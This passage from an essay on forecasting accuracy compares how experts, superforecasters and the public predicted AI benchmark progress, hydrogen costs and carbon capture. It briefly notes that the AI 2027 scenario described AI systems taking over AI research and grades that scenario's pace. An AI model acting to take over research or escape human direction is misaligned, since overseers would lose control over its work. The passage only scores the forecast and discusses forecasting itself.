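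The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI. Across four measures of progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters 9.7%. One of the outcomes was a gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which experts had given 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

But the experts overestimated progress in some technologies, whereas Clarke's law would suggest that they underestimate it. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and they captured 0.01 million. The superforecasters were also too optimistic on both questions, but less so.

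More recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too low as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the set contained only 15 problems, so the jump consisted of a few extra solutions.

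The same thing happened the following spring with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task a system can complete 80% of the time, measuring length by how long a skilled person would take. The best figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median end-of-year forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a system at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The three groups' forecasts were so similar that expertise can't have made much difference here.

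Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own forecasts and other people's over 18 months and suggests a reason they were too low. On many tests, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, but people who see a score go up by two points tend to expect another two points. Like the students' mistakes about bathtubs, this is a mistake about the shape of a curve, and someone could avoid it without knowing how AI works. Although forecasters underestimated what the systems could do on tests, Todd notes that most of them, including him, correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now.

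Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025, described AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that in an earlier survey, the combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on test scores, too low on companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI.

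In Todd's comparison, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts came closer, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. People closer to the mechanism may judge better, but company heads also see their newest systems' results months before anyone else, so they may simply have had a longer track record to extrapolate from.
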